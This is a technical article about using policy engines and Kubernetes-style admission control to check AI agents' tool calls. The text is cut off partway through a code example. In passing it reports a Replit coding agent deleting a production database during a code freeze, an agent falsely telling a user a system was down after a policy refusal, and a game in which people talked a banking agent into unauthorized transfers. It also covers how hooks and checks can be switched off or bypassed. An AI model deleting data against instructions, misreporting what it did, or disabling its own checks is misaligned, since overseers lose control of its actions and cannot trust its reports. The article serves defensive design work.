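# What policy-as-code and Kubernetes admission control teach about governing AI agent actions

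## Policy engines, admission control and the actions of AI agents

Policy-as-code means writing an organisation's operating rules in a machine-readable language, so that software can enforce the rules and people can review, version and test them like other code. It spread in the late 2010s among teams that run large computing infrastructure. Its best-known application is admission control in Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs programs across a group of machines called a cluster. Admission control checks each proposed change to the cluster against a set of rules before Kubernetes stores the change.

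Companies now apply the same tools to AI agents. An agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund, and ordinary software carries them out. Each action starts as a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. Policy software takes structured requests as input, so it seems well suited to checking tool calls. How well suited it is depends on the details of both systems, including how Kubernetes processes a change before it enters a cluster.

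### A write request in Kubernetes

Suppose a developer named Bob wants to run a program. He writes a short file describing a Pod, the smallest unit that Kubernetes runs. A Pod consists of one or more containers, which are programs packaged with their own files. Bob submits the file to the API server, which handles every request to read or change the cluster's state. The iximiuz Labs tutorial *Kubernetes* lists eight steps between that submission and etcd, the database that holds the cluster's state. Six of them matter here, and the other two mostly convert data formats.

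Authentication establishes who Bob is but doesn't determine what he may do. It takes the whole HTTP request as input, though in practice it examines the headers or a certificate, and it returns a username, sometimes with group memberships.

Kubernetes authorizes a request based on the username, the requested action and the object it affects. In an example from the Kubernetes documentation, Bob may read Pods in one namespace (a named partition of the cluster) called projectCaribou. Kubernetes denies his requests to write there or to read in any other namespace. A cluster can use several authorization modules, and approval from any one of them is enough. None of them has access to the object's contents, so authorization can determine whether Bob may create Pods in projectCaribou, but not whether he may create a Pod with particular software or privileges.

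Admission control fills that gap, in two rounds. Mutating admission controllers run first. They can reject the object or change it, for example by adding a missing label, injecting a helper container or setting a default memory limit. By the time an outside check receives the Pod, it may look little like Bob's file. Kyverno's *Kubernetes Admission Controllers* shows a short Pod file next to what such a check may receive, which includes storage volumes, an access token and resource requests added by the server. A rule tested only against hand-written files will eventually produce unexpected results.

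Schema validation then checks whether the finished object has the fields and values that its type requires. A Pod without containers fails, but a well-formed Pod that takes full control of its host machine passes because this stage checks only form. The official Kubernetes page on API access puts object validation after all of admission, but iximiuz Labs places it between the two rounds and suggests testing this by submitting a Pod that lacks a container image and also exceeds a processor limit. The schema error comes back first, and the second round of admission never receives the Pod.

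That second round consists of validating admission controllers, which examine the final object but cannot change it. They accept it, reject it, or accept it with a warning. One rejection ends the request, whereas in authorization one approval is enough to allow it. The Kubernetes documentation stresses that requests that only read objects bypass all admission control. Admission rules therefore cannot stop anyone from reading a password stored in the cluster, so authorization has to do that. A new admission rule also does not affect stored objects until somebody updates them.

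The last step stores the description without making any decision or running anything. Other components read it afterwards and act on it. Pods created in the iximiuz practice environment, for example, stay pending forever because it contains only an API server and a database. Admission control therefore evaluates a description of what someone wants before any machine has acted on it.

### The engine and the enforcement point

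A policy engine is software that takes a request and a set of rules and returns a decision. The enforcement point is where the system stops the request, queries the engine and applies the decision. In Kubernetes the API server is always the enforcement point, but the engine and its rules can be inside it or elsewhere. If the engine runs elsewhere, the API server calls it through an admission webhook. It sends the object over the network to a separate server and waits for a reply, whose most important field is `allowed`. If no reply comes, a setting determines whether the request goes through (failing open) or fails (failing closed).

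Open Policy Agent's *Philosophy* observes that policy is often hard-coded into the service it governs. It argues that separating the two lets the people responsible for a rule read, change and distribute it without rebuilding the service. However, even a correct decision by a policy engine has no effect unless something enforces it, and the engine cannot stop a request that never reaches it.

Five engines and languages recur in this field. Four began in infrastructure, and most are hosted by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), the Linux Foundation body that also hosts Kubernetes and ranks its projects as sandbox, incubating or graduated.

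Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a general-purpose policy engine. It accepts any structured data as input, and users write its rules in Rego, a declarative language. A Rego rule whose conditions find no match returns no value rather than false, so users add a line such as `default allow := false` to turn the missing value into a refusal. OPA has held graduated status since 2021, according to heise online's *Apple acquires developer of the Open Policy Agent*. Its creators, who came from the company Styra, announced no change to its governance or licence when they moved to Apple in August 2025.

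Gatekeeper, from the same project, packages OPA as an admission webhook for Kubernetes. In July 2026, CNCF still listed it among the widely used tools for checking the origin of container software.

The company Nirmata created Kyverno and contributed it to CNCF in 2020. Its rules are Kubernetes objects, so cluster operators can write them in the format they already use. Kyverno graduated in March 2026. CNCF's *Kyverno reaches graduation after demonstrating broad enterprise adoption* (2026) quotes a LinkedIn engineer who says it handles more than 20,000 admission requests a minute under stress, across more than 230 clusters. According to the same announcement, Kyverno will support gateways that carry agents' tool calls.

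Kubernetes also has built-in admission policies, written in the Common Expression Language (CEL), a small expression language from Google. The API server evaluates these policies itself, which avoids the delay of a network call and the risk of a second server failing. Validating policies have been stable since version 1.30. InfoQ (2026) reported that mutating policies reached general availability in version 1.36.

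Cedar is narrower, designed only for authorization. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, released it as open source in 2023. Because Cedar has no loops and keeps no state, developers can translate a rule into a mathematical formula and prove things about it, such as that it can never permit any request. According to AWS's *Cedar Joins CNCF as a Sandbox Project*, Cedar's developers verified the language specification with the theorem prover Lean and test the implementation against it. Sandbox is the lowest project rank at the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), though Cloudflare and MongoDB already use the language.

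### A rule against privileged containers

A privileged container has nearly all the powers of the machine it runs on, so a program that takes over such a container can usually take over the machine. Many clusters bar them. In CEL the rule looks like this:

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: "no-privileged.example.com"
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
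  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["CREATE", "UPDATE"]
      resources: ["pods", "pods/ephemeralcontainers"]
  validations:
  - expression: >-
      object.spec.containers.all(c,
        !has(c.securityContext) ||
        !has(c.securityContext.privileged) ||
        !c.securityContext.privileged)
    message: "Privileged containers are not allowed"
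  - expression: >-
      !has(object.spec.initContainers) ||
      object.spec.initContainers.all(c,
        !has(c.securityContext) ||
        !has(c.securityContext.privileged) ||
        !c.securityContext.privileged)
    message: "Privileged init containers are not allowed"
  - expression: >-
      !has(object.spec.ephemeralContainers) ||
      object.spec.ephemeralContainers.all(c,
        !has(c.securityContext) ||
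        !has(c.securityContext.privileged) ||
        !c.securityContext.privileged)
    message: "Privileged debug containers are not allowed"
```

The first four lines give the object's kind and name. `failurePolicy: Fail` makes the API server reject the request if an expression produces an error. The block under `matchConstraints` limits the check to requests that create or update Pods. The empty `apiGroups` entry stands for the core group of Kubernetes types, which includes Pods.

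The test is under `validations`. `object` is the Pod after mutation, and `.all(c, ...)` requires the condition to hold for every container `c`. The condition has three parts joined by `||`, meaning "or", so a container passes if it has no security settings, if those settings leave out the `privileged` field, or if the field is false. The two `has` tests are needed because most containers leave these fields out, and reading a missing field is an error. Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* explains that once the first half of an "or" is true, CEL skips the rest.

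The policy needs three expressions because a Pod can hold containers in three separate lists: ordinary containers, init containers that run at start-up, and ephemeral containers added later for debugging. A rule that checks only the first list looks correct but leaves the other two unchecked. The last two lists may be absent, so their expressions first test whether they exist. Ephemeral containers are added through a separate API endpoint, which is why `resources` has a second entry.

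None of this takes effect until a second object, a binding, switches the policy on:

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
metadata:
  name: "no-privileged-binding"
spec:
  policyName: "no-privileged.example.com"
  validationActions: [Deny]
```

`policyName` identifies the rule, and `Deny` rejects any request that fails its test, while `Warn` and `Audit` only report the failure. Say Bob has permission to create Pods this time and submits a privileged one. He passes authentication and authorization, and his file passes schema validation, but the API server rejects the request in the final round and returns the rule's message.

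### From a model's proposal to an executed tool call

A language model only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer wraps it in software that runs a loop. The software sends the model the conversation so far, with a list of the available tools and their arguments. The model returns either an answer or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation, and starts the loop again.

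Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024 and that now sits under the Agentic AI Foundation. One MCP request lists the tools that a server offers and another calls one of them. Stripped of its envelope, a call to refund $400 looks like this:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "RefundTarget___process_refund",
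    "arguments": { "orderId": "12345", "amount": 400 }
  }
}
```

There are two convenient places for a check between the model's output and the payment. One is a hook, a function that the agent's own software runs just before it executes a tool. Classmethod's *I tried writing tool authorization for Strands Agents with Cedar policies* describes such a hook in an AWS agent framework. The hook blocks every call that no rule permits, and it blocks all tools if the software cannot establish whom the agent is acting for. The other place is a gateway, a separate server between the agent and its tools that receives each call as a network message. A gateway checks only the calls that pass through it, so it misses calls to tools that the agent runs locally or reaches at another address.

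Either one can play the role of the API server in the Kubernetes example by stopping the request, querying an engine and applying the answer. Once a Pod is approved and stored, other components still have to act on it, whereas a refund tool that receives an approved call pays the customer.

### Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

The policy feature of Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, is a gateway check of this kind. It became generally available in March 2026. A customer creates a policy engine, adds rules, and attaches it to an AgentCore Gateway, which then evaluates each tool call before passing it on. The rules are written in Cedar or in Dogwood, a newer AWS language that accepts every valid Cedar rule and adds conditions about earlier events in a session, which plain Cedar cannot express. An engine can also be set to record decisions without enforcing them. Other products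 offer similar checks. For example, the open-source agentgateway can restrict individual MCP tools according to the user's login token.

The gateway also uses the engine to filter the list of tools an agent requests. It leaves out any tool that the current rules would refuse in every case, so the model has no reason to try it.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues from the loop described above that controls belong at the boundary of the software that runs tools for a model, because the model can affect the outside world only through that software. A rule in the prompt is weaker because the model has to interpret it. The model may misread the rule, or it may be misled by prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text the model will read, such as a web page or a tool's reply. Checks inside each tool are more reliable,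 but they end up scattered across many codebases, and an auditor has trouble finding them all.

AWS bases its argument on design, and the misbehaving retail agent in its post is hypothetical, but there are real cases. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor, during a code freeze. Lemkin had told the agent in writing to change nothing without his permission. The freeze existed only as text in the agent's instructions, and the agent still had write access to the database. If the database or a gateway had refused writes during the freeze, the outcome would not have depended on whether the model followed those instructions.

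AWS also calls the gateway a single checkpoint that the model "can't circumvent". That holds only for calls routed through the gateway, so AWS customers must make sure that no other route exists. AWS acknowledges a second limit. The user's identity comes from a signed login token that the model cannot alter, but the model supplies the arguments of the call. A rule can therefore cap the amount of a refund but cannot determine whether the customer deserves one.

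### A rule permitting refunds under $500

AWS's documentation returns again and again to the example of a refund tool. In a short form, the rule reads:

```
permit(
  // who is asking: any logged-in user
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  // which tool the agent wants to run
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTarget___process_refund",
  // which gateway the call passes through
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:eu-west-1:111122223333:gateway/refunds"
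)
when { context.input.amount < 500 };
```

The engine ignores lines that begin with `//`, which are comments. `permit` is the effect of the rule if everything after it matches. The `principal` is whoever is making the request, here any user who logged in through OAuth, a common standard for delegated access. The `action` is the tool, under the exact name that the gateway gives it. The `resource` is the gateway, identified by its full Amazon address. The `when` clause requires the amount argument to be less than 500, so a refund of exactly $500 does not qualify.

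AWS's *Policy Overview* describes how the gateway translates the MCP message into these terms before the engine applies the rule. The user identifier in the login token becomes the principal, and the tool name becomes the action. The arguments go into `context.input`, and other details from the token, such as the user's role, become tags that a rule can test. One Cedar rule can therefore test both who is asking and what the request contains, which Kubernetes handles separately. It also covers tools that only read data, because the gateway treats a lookup like any other tool call.

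If the agent proposes a $400 refund on order 12345, the user, the tool and the gateway all match, 400 is less than 500, and the engine returns ALLOW. If the agent then proposes a $600 refund on the same order, the condition is false, so the rule does not match and the engine returns DENY. No rule forbids a $600 refund, but Cedar works by default deny, which means it refuses every request that no rule permits. Someone could allow $600 refunds by adding a second `permit` with a higher limit, perhaps for supervisors, without changing the first.

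Suppose next that the fraud team is investigating order 12345 and wants no money to leave on it:

```
forbid(
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTarget___process_refund",
  resource
)
when { context.input.orderId == "12345" };
```

The rule puts no constraints on `principal` or `resource`, so it applies to every user and every gateway attached to the engine. The $400 refund now matches one rule that permits it and one that forbids it. Under the procedure in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the result is DENY if any `forbid` matches, ALLOW if no `forbid` matches and at least one `permit` does, and DENY otherwise. The order of the rules doesn't matter.

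| Proposed refund | With the permit alone | With the forbid added |
|---|---|---|
| $400 on order 12345 | ALLOW | DENY |
| $400 on order 67890 | ALLOW | ALLOW |
| $600 on order 12345 | DENY | DENY |
| $600 on order 67890 | DENY | DENY |

Both $600 refunds are denied, but for different reasons. A broader `permit` would allow the refund on order 67890. The refund on order 12345 will be denied as long as the `forbid` is in place, regardless of any `permit`.

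Kubernetes does something similar in two stages. Authorization needs one approval, like `permit`, and any admission controller can then veto the request, like `forbid`. An admission rule can only restrict what authorization has allowed. In a cluster with no custom admission rules, Kubernetes therefore admits Bob's privileged Pod if he has permission to create Pods and no built-in check rejects it. By contrast, an AgentCore policy engine with no rules denies everything, according to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*.

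## Placing the check, and what happens when it fails

A rule such as the $500 refund limit works only if every refund request reaches the enforcement point and the policy engine returns a decision. Kubernetes mostly meets the first condition by design, because nearly every change to a cluster goes through one server. Agents have no equivalent server, so the people who deploy them have to decide where to put the check and what should happen when it fails.

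### One gate into the cluster

Users, deployment pipelines and the cluster's own components all make their changes through the API server, so the same admission rules apply to a Pod that Bob creates from his laptop and one that an automatic scaling program creates. Neither Bob's tools nor the scaling program needs extra code for this.

Admission control still doesn't check everything. Reads skip it. Operators also exempt whole namespaces, especially kube-system, which holds Kubernetes' own components. Cisco's *The dark side of Kubernetes admission webhooks* (2021) advises exempting kube-system unless there is a very good reason not to, since one failed check there can stop core components from starting. But anyone who can create Pods in an exempt kube-system then avoids the rules. Selecting objects by label is riskier still. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* warns that users may be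 able to skip a webhook that selects objects this way by setting the labels themselves.

Admission control also doesn't check what a container does once it is running. A Pod that satisfies every rule can later start sending customer data to an outside address without making a request to the API server. An admission controller can refuse a request to connect to a running Pod, but it doesn't receive what somebody types after connecting.

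Kubernetes documents several ways to bypass admission control. The kubelet, the program that starts containers on each machine, also runs Pods described in a local directory. If one of those Pods fails admission, the kubelet doesn't register it with the API server but still runs it. A caller can also use the kubelet's own network interface to run commands in any container on the machine, with no admission check and no entry in the Kubernetes audit log. The `get` permission on `nodes/proxy` is enough to do this, although it looks read-only. Anyone with a certificate that etcd trusts can rewrite the database directly. Operators block these routes with file permissions, network rules and careful handling of certificates, so even a single checkpoint at the API server depends on controls elsewhere.

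### Four places to check an agent

An agent often has several routes to the outside world from the start. A coding agent might call a ticket system over MCP, edit files on a developer's laptop and run shell commands, and only the calls to the ticket system would normally cross a gateway. There are four places where a team can put a check:

| Place | What the check receives | What it misses | Who could switch it off |
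|---|---|---|---|
| Hook in the agent's process | Tool name, arguments and session details, for local and remote tools | What a program does after the tool starts it; agents without the hook | Whoever controls the agent's settings, possibly the agent itself |
| Gateway | Remote calls from every connected agent, with the login token | Local tools, shell commands and direct connections | The team that runs the gateway, or anyone who opens another route |
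| The tool's own server | Every request to that tool, including requests from people, and the current data | Calls to other tools; often, which agent is using a shared account | The tool's owner |
| Operating system | Files, processes and network connections, including those of child programs | The business meaning of a permitted connection | The machine's administrator |

Operating-system controls, usually called a sandbox, cover the most actions but can't apply most business rules. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) gives an example in which an agent limited to $100 per transaction tries to charge $500. The sandbox permits connections to the payment service, so the charge goes through, whereas a hook that checks the amount would refuse it.

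A hook can approve the command that starts a script, but it can't check which files the script then opens. Uchibeke quotes NVIDIA's security guidance, which calls application-level controls "insufficient" for this reason and recommends fully virtualized environments. The effects of a shell command are also hard to work out from its text. Some systems fall between application-level controls and full virtualization. ceLLMate, a sandbox for agents that use a web browser, maps web requests to meaningful actions and refuses those that no rule permits. In the results Uchibeke cites, it blocked all 12 simulated prompt injection attacks and added 7–15% to response times.

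A check in the tool's own server is the hardest to bypass, because the request reaches that server whichever route it takes. The server can also look up facts that the request doesn't contain, such as whether a customer has already had a refund. The drawback, which AWS raised, is that the rules are scattered across many codebases.

### The case for hooks

*Secure Agents*, an article on the developer site DEV, argues for hooks with a story in which an employee, Alice, asks an internal agent to cancel a vendor contract. The contract is worth more than $10,000 and has no manager's approval, so a policy server on the network refuses the call with HTTP status 403, "Forbidden". The agent treats the refusal as a malfunction, tries three times and tells Alice that the procurement system isn't responding. She files an IT ticket for a nonexistent outage. With a hook, according to *Secure Agents*, the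 framework gives the model a written reason as if it were the tool's reply, and the agent can tell Alice to get approval.

This is a real advantage, though the network hop only partly explains it. A gateway can also put an explanation in its response, if its developers write one and the agent's software passes it to the model. A hook doesn't guarantee a useful reason either. *Secure Agents* tests its Cedar rules on six cases, five of which should end in refusal. Two of the refusals name the rule responsible, such as `forbid_cross_tenant`. The other three return only "no permit matched", and one of those is Alice's case, an expensive contract without approval. Under default deny, the engine can report that no rule permitted the call, but not what would have permitted it. Whoever writes the rules has to add that, for instance by writing a separate `forbid` for unapproved contracts over $10,000.

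A hook can also read the session's details directly, including the user's role and whether an approval exists, whereas a remote policy server has to be sent them. But the hook is easier to tamper with because it shares a process with the agent. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification for checking agents' actions, warns that a compromised agent could alter the information its own check relies on. Where security matters most, it recommends running the engine in a separate process or signing that information.

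Switching a hook off can be easier than attacking it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the `disableAllHooks` setting turns off every hook, according to Claude Code Cookbook's *Chapter 19 Settings Configuration and Hooks*. Some settings files sit in the project directory, where an agent with permission to edit the project might be able to change them. Anthropic also offers managed settings, which an organisation controls centrally and which user and project settings cannot override. Adding `allowManagedHooksOnly` to the managed settings stops developers' own hooks from running but keeps the organisation's. A company that relies on hooks for security needs something like this, because otherwise the hooks work only if developers leave them on.

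### Measurements from the Open Agent Passport

Uchibeke built and measured a hook of this kind, the Open Agent Passport. Each agent has a "passport", a signed file that lists what it may do and its limits, such as $5,000 per transaction. Before every tool call, the hook sends the call to a policy engine and waits for a decision. The engine refuses the call if the passport is inactive, if the passport doesn't list the capability, if no rules exist for that capability, or if the agent's identity isn't verified to a high enough level. It then checks the rules one by one and refuses the call if it violates any of them. The engine signs and records each decision. If the engine is unavailable, the hook refuses the call, although an operator can set it to fail open during development.

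The test was a public game in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorized transfers, with a $5,000 prize for beating the hardest of five levels. It produced 4,437 policy decisions in 1,151 sessions. On the easiest level, the rules allowed almost everything, so the model was the only real obstacle. Players made 788 attempts on that level, and 588 of them, or 74.6%, succeeded. In 202 attempts, the model never proposed a transfer. These figures add up to slightly more than 788 because seven of the successes predate the full installation of the hook. On the hardest level, with the same model, none of the 879 attempts succeeded.

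The 74.6% is probably the more informative number, because it measures how often persuasion worked against a model with almost no checks behind it. The zero is less surprising than it looks, because the paper describes the strict policy as having no capabilities and a limit of $0, and a policy engine can easily refuse everything. Still, nobody tricked a transfer past the hook. But a useful refund agent needs rules that permit some payments, and the paper gives no success rates for the three levels in between. Uchibeke acknowledges that players chose their own levels and mostly tried persuasion rather than technical attacks, and discloses that he founded the company that develops the system.

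The cloud version took a median of 53 milliseconds per decision over 1,000 requests, not counting the network trip. The local version was surprisingly slower, at 174 milliseconds, because it started a separate Python program for each check. Applying the rules took only about 15 of the cloud version's 53 milliseconds, and the rest went on fetching the passport, signing the decision and handling the connection. *Secure Agents*, which loads the Cedar engine into the agent's process once and keeps it there, reports evaluation times in microseconds. Any of these delays is tolerable for a tool call that takes a second.

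### The case for gateways, and the MCP headers

A hook needs separate code for each agent framework. The Open Agent Passport has five adapters in production, one per framework, and someone has to install and update the right one on every agent. A gateway, the closest thing an agent system has to the Kubernetes API server, needs no adapters. It applies one set of rules to every agent that connects through it, including new agents built by other teams, and keeps one log.

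An agent may still be able to reach the tool by routes that bypass the gateway. The usual remedy is to make the tool refuse requests that don't come from the gateway, either through network rules or by keeping the tool's password on the gateway. The July 2026 MCP specification helps a little. InfoQ's *MCP Goes Stateless* (2026) reports that clients now name the server for which they want a login token, so that only that server accepts it. A tool contacted directly should therefore reject a token issued for the gateway.

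The same specification made gateways cheaper to run. Previously every MCP request went to one address, whether it listed tools or moved money, and the difference lay inside the message body. Each gateway had to unpack the body of every request to find out. Clients must now copy the type of request and the name of the tool into HTTP headers, the labelled lines that come before the body. For the $400 refund on order 12345, the lines above the body would include these:

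```http
Mcp-Name: RefundTarget___process_refund
Mcp-Param-Order: 12345
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
```

An ordinary rate limiter can now cap refund calls without understanding MCP. The `Mcp-Param-Order` header appears only if the tool's developer has marked `orderId` to be copied into it. With that header, a gateway could apply the fraud team's block on order 12345 without reading the body. The $500 limit is harder to enforce this way because Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) lets developers mark text, whole numbers and true-or-false values, but not the general `number` type. If the refund tool accepts decimal amounts, the gateway has to read the body to check them.

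Headers also let a client cheat in a new way, by naming a harmless lookup in the header and putting a refund in the body. The specification requires servers to compare the two and reject any mismatch with an error. Older versions of MCP have no such check, so the specification also advises gateways that enforce policy on these headers to reject requests with an older version number or none. Tigera's *The New MCP Headers Are a Gift to Gateways* recommends that gateways use the headers alone to refuse requests but read the body before allowing anything sensitive. Tigera sells a gateway, but the advice is sound, because otherwise the gateway relies on a different server to compare the header and body. Tigera also points out that the two headers don't identify the caller or record what happened.

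The same release removed sessions from MCP. Before that, a client could be tied to the copy of a server that held its session. Now any copy can handle any request, so a company can run several copies of its gateway and lose one without interrupting the agents.

### When the check does not answer

Spare copies reduce failures but don't prevent them. Kubernetes operators have struggled for years with admission webhooks that stop responding. The webhook's server may have crashed, its certificate may have expired, or it may be waiting for another service. A faulty rule can also crash the engine that evaluates it, as one did at Google Cloud in June 2025.

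The webhook's timeout sets how long the API server waits for a response, from 1 to 30 seconds, with a default of 10. If the call times out or fails with any other error, `failurePolicy` determines what happens to the request. `Fail`, the default, rejects it, while `Ignore` lets it continue as if the webhook didn't exist, which is called failing open. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* recommends short timeouts, since a healthy webhook typically responds in milliseconds. Long timeouts are especially harmful with mutating webhooks, because these run one after another and their delays add up, whereas validating webhooks run in parallel.

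A rejection caused by a broken webhook can look much like a policy refusal to the person who sent the request. The API server therefore counts them separately, using the label `calling_webhook_error` for failed calls and `no_error` for refusals in its rejection metric. An agent gateway needs to make the same distinction, including in the message it returns to the model, because the agent should stop asking after a refusal but can reasonably try again after a timeout.

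### The Jetstack outage

In *How a simple admission webhook lead to a cluster outage*, Egan describes an outage involving `Fail` during a routine upgrade by Jetstack, a company that builds Kubernetes platforms for clients. The upgrade was to a development cluster on Google's managed Kubernetes service that many teams used during the working day. Jetstack had installed Open Policy Agent on the cluster as a validating webhook. It had already done the same upgrade on another test environment that day without trouble.

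The cluster had several control-plane machines, each with a copy of the API server. Google's service upgraded one of them, which then took all the traffic until the others could be upgraded. As the second machine started up, its API server tried to update a small configuration object in kube-system. The update was a write, so it went to the webhook, but Open Policy Agent did not respond and the update timed out. Without that update, the machine could not pass its health check, so it crashed, restarted and crashed again, and the upgrade stopped halfway.

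The failure then spread to machines that had nothing to do with policy. The API server was now only intermittently available, so the kubelets could not reliably report that their machines were healthy. Google's auto-repair feature treats a machine that has not reported for about ten minutes as broken and replaces it. It kept destroying and recreating the cluster's machines, and every team lost its running applications.

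With help from Google's support staff, Jetstack traced the problem to the webhook and restored the cluster by deleting the webhook's configuration during one of the moments when the API server responded. The deletion could work because, as Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control* explains, changes to webhook configurations don't pass through webhooks.

Jetstack's rules applied to only two types of object, both concerned with network traffic, but it was sending the webhook far more than it needed to check, including the configuration object that made the upgrade fail. Afterwards the team limited the webhook to those two types and to the namespaces that developers use, and added a probe that restarts Open Policy Agent when it stops responding. It considered turning off auto-repair but decided against it. Egan adds that an alert on API response times might have caught the problem earlier,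 since every create and update request may have slowed down from the day the webhook was installed.

### Checks that block their own restart

A webhook can also prevent its own recovery. The Kubernetes documentation describes a webhook that rejects any new Pod without the label `env: prod`, and whose own Pods lack that label. This works until a machine fails and Kubernetes tries to move the webhook to another one. The surviving copy then rejects the replacement for the lost one. Two webhooks that check each other's Pods have a similar problem, because if both go down at once, neither can start. A webhook that checks the networking software it needs to receive requests can also block its own recovery.

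The remedy is to exempt the webhook's own namespace, and whatever else it depends on, from its checks. Each exemption also leaves a gap in enforcement, so operators have to restrict who can create anything there. An agent gateway can get stuck in the same way if its login service, or the agent meant to repair the gateway, can only be reached through the gateway.

Kubernetes recommends letting mutating webhooks fail open and adding a validating check on the final object. Suppose a mutating webhook adds a setting that stops containers from running as the root user, and the webhook goes down. With `Fail`, Kubernetes rejects every new Pod, including those that already have the setting. If the webhook fails open and a validating check follows, Kubernetes rejects only the Pods that lack the setting. A built-in CEL policy suits the validating check because it doesn't depend on a second server that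 could also go down.

The same arrangement works for a gateway that edits tool calls, for example by removing card numbers from outgoing messages. If the editing step fails, the message can continue to a final check that refuses it only if it still contains a card number.

### Failing open or closed, by type of action

Agent products don't share Kubernetes' default. In Claude Code, a hook blocks a tool call by exiting with code 2. Anthropic's documentation lists other error codes as non-blocking, so execution continues. Python programs exit with code 1 when they crash, so a bug that crashes a Python hook lets the call proceed unless another permission check stops it. Newer versions let the operator choose blocking instead. Microsoft's draft specification is less clear. It requires a refusal whenever the engine hits an unexpected error, and its examples include errors in reaching an outside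 engine such as Open Policy Agent. Elsewhere, it applies the default action, which is "allow", if all the outside engines return errors. Anyone who adopts such a product should shut down the policy engine in a test environment and see which calls still go through.

A single failure setting is rarely right for every action. An example in Kubernetes' webhook documentation uses two entries, which can share one server. One covers most requests and fails open, while the other covers changes to access permissions and fails closed, though specially authorized users can bypass it. Agents' actions can be divided in a similar way.

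For irreversible actions, such as paying a refund, sending an email or deleting data without a backup, the check should fail closed. Refusing an action usually does less harm here than in a cluster. At Jetstack, refusals stopped the components that kept the system running, whereas a customer whose refund fails can wait an hour. Agents that repair live systems are an exception, and they need a human who can reach the system without going through the check. Retrying after the policy engine times out is safe because the tool hasn't run yet. If the payment tool times out, the payment may already have gone through, and a retry could pay it twice.

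Reversible writes, such as labelling a ticket or saving a draft, can fail open if the gateway records each unchecked call and the previous value, and somebody runs the rules over those calls later. There should be a cap on unchecked calls, since an agent can make hundreds of small edits in the minutes before anyone notices that the policy engine is down.

Reads of a product catalogue can fail open, but reads of customer records or passwords should fail closed. Whatever an agent reads enters the model's context and can end up in a message to an outsider, which nobody can take back. Web pages may also contain planted instructions, so an agent that reads them unchecked should not be able to make unchecked writes in the same session.

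These rules require the gateway to sort calls while the engine is unavailable. It can sort a call to `process_refund` by the tool name in the `Mcp-Name` header, but the name isn't enough for `execute_sql`, an example tool in the MCP specification, because its query might read a table or delete it. The gateway should treat tools like that as irreversible actions unless the account they use has read-only access, in which case they can follow the rule for reads of the same data.

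## Rules over one request, a sequence of actions, and their effects

A policy engine can decide only on the information it receives. The rule against privileged containers works because a Pod description contains all the information needed to apply it. Many tool calls contain much less, and often lack the information needed to distinguish a harmless call from a harmful one.

### Desired state and actions

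A Pod description specifies how part of the cluster should look, which Kubernetes calls the desired state. By the final round of admission, the description is complete and each field has a known type, such as `privileged`, which can only be true or false. Kubernetes also keeps the description, so a team that adds a rule today can scan the cluster for older Pods that break it. Sending the description twice is harmless because the API server rejects a second Pod with the same name.

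Most admission rules can be checked using only the one object in the request. Resource quotas, which cap how much memory a namespace may use or how many Pods it may contain, are an exception because they need a running total.

A tool call describes an action. The refund call resembles a Pod description because it has an order number and an amount in named fields. But an email tool's schema may require only that `body` is text, and a shell tool's schema may require only that `command` is text. The command `python cleanup.py` passes any such check, whether the script empties a temporary folder or deletes customer records. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) judges commands by their observed effects instead of their text, with false-positive rates of 2.3% and 5.0% on two benchmarks.

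Whether a call is harmful can also depend on earlier calls. A $400 refund may be fine once but a serious mistake the fifth time on the same order. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a paper on checking agents' tool calls, gives two more examples. A company may want an agent to change a record only after reading it, or to make a change at most once, even if the agent retries after an unclear reply.

Plain Cedar gives the same answer to the same request, whatever happened before. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) calls this a limitation for agents whose work depends on the order of their actions. Such agents need stateful rules, whose decisions depend on earlier events as well as the current request.

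### Dogwood

AWS released Dogwood, the extended form of Cedar that AgentCore accepts, in August 2026. Its rules refer to events. According to AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, a tool call can produce three kinds:

- a request event, when the gateway authorizes the call
- a response event, when the tool returns successfully
- an error event, when a rule denies the call or the tool fails

Each event includes the call's arguments and the identity of the caller. Only a response event includes the tool's output.

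A Dogwood rule searches these events in a block that begins `when temporal`. The following rule refuses a second refund on the same order within 24 hours:

```
forbid(
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTarget___process_refund",
  resource
)
when temporal {
  formerly within 24h
    AgentCore::Action::"RefundTarget___process_refund"::response{
      eventResource: resource,
      input.orderId: context.input.orderId
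    }
};
```

`formerly within 24h` is true if a refund with the same order number as the current call was completed through the same gateway in the past 24 hours. The rule matches on `response` because AWS includes the current call in the history. If it matched on `request`, every refund would match itself and the gateway would refuse them all.

Other operators count events, add up their arguments, or test whether a condition has held since some event. A company can use the last kind to limit each approval to one transfer, by permitting a transfer only if none has completed since the latest approval. AWS also shows a rule that guards against invented account numbers, a mistake typical of language models. It permits a transfer only if an earlier lookup in the same session returned that account.

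Cedar still makes the final decision. As InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* explains, Dogwood translates each temporal condition into a field of the request's `context`. Before Cedar runs, the Dogwood interpreter searches the event history and fills in that field. For the refund rule above, Cedar in effect evaluates something like this, with an invented field name:

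```
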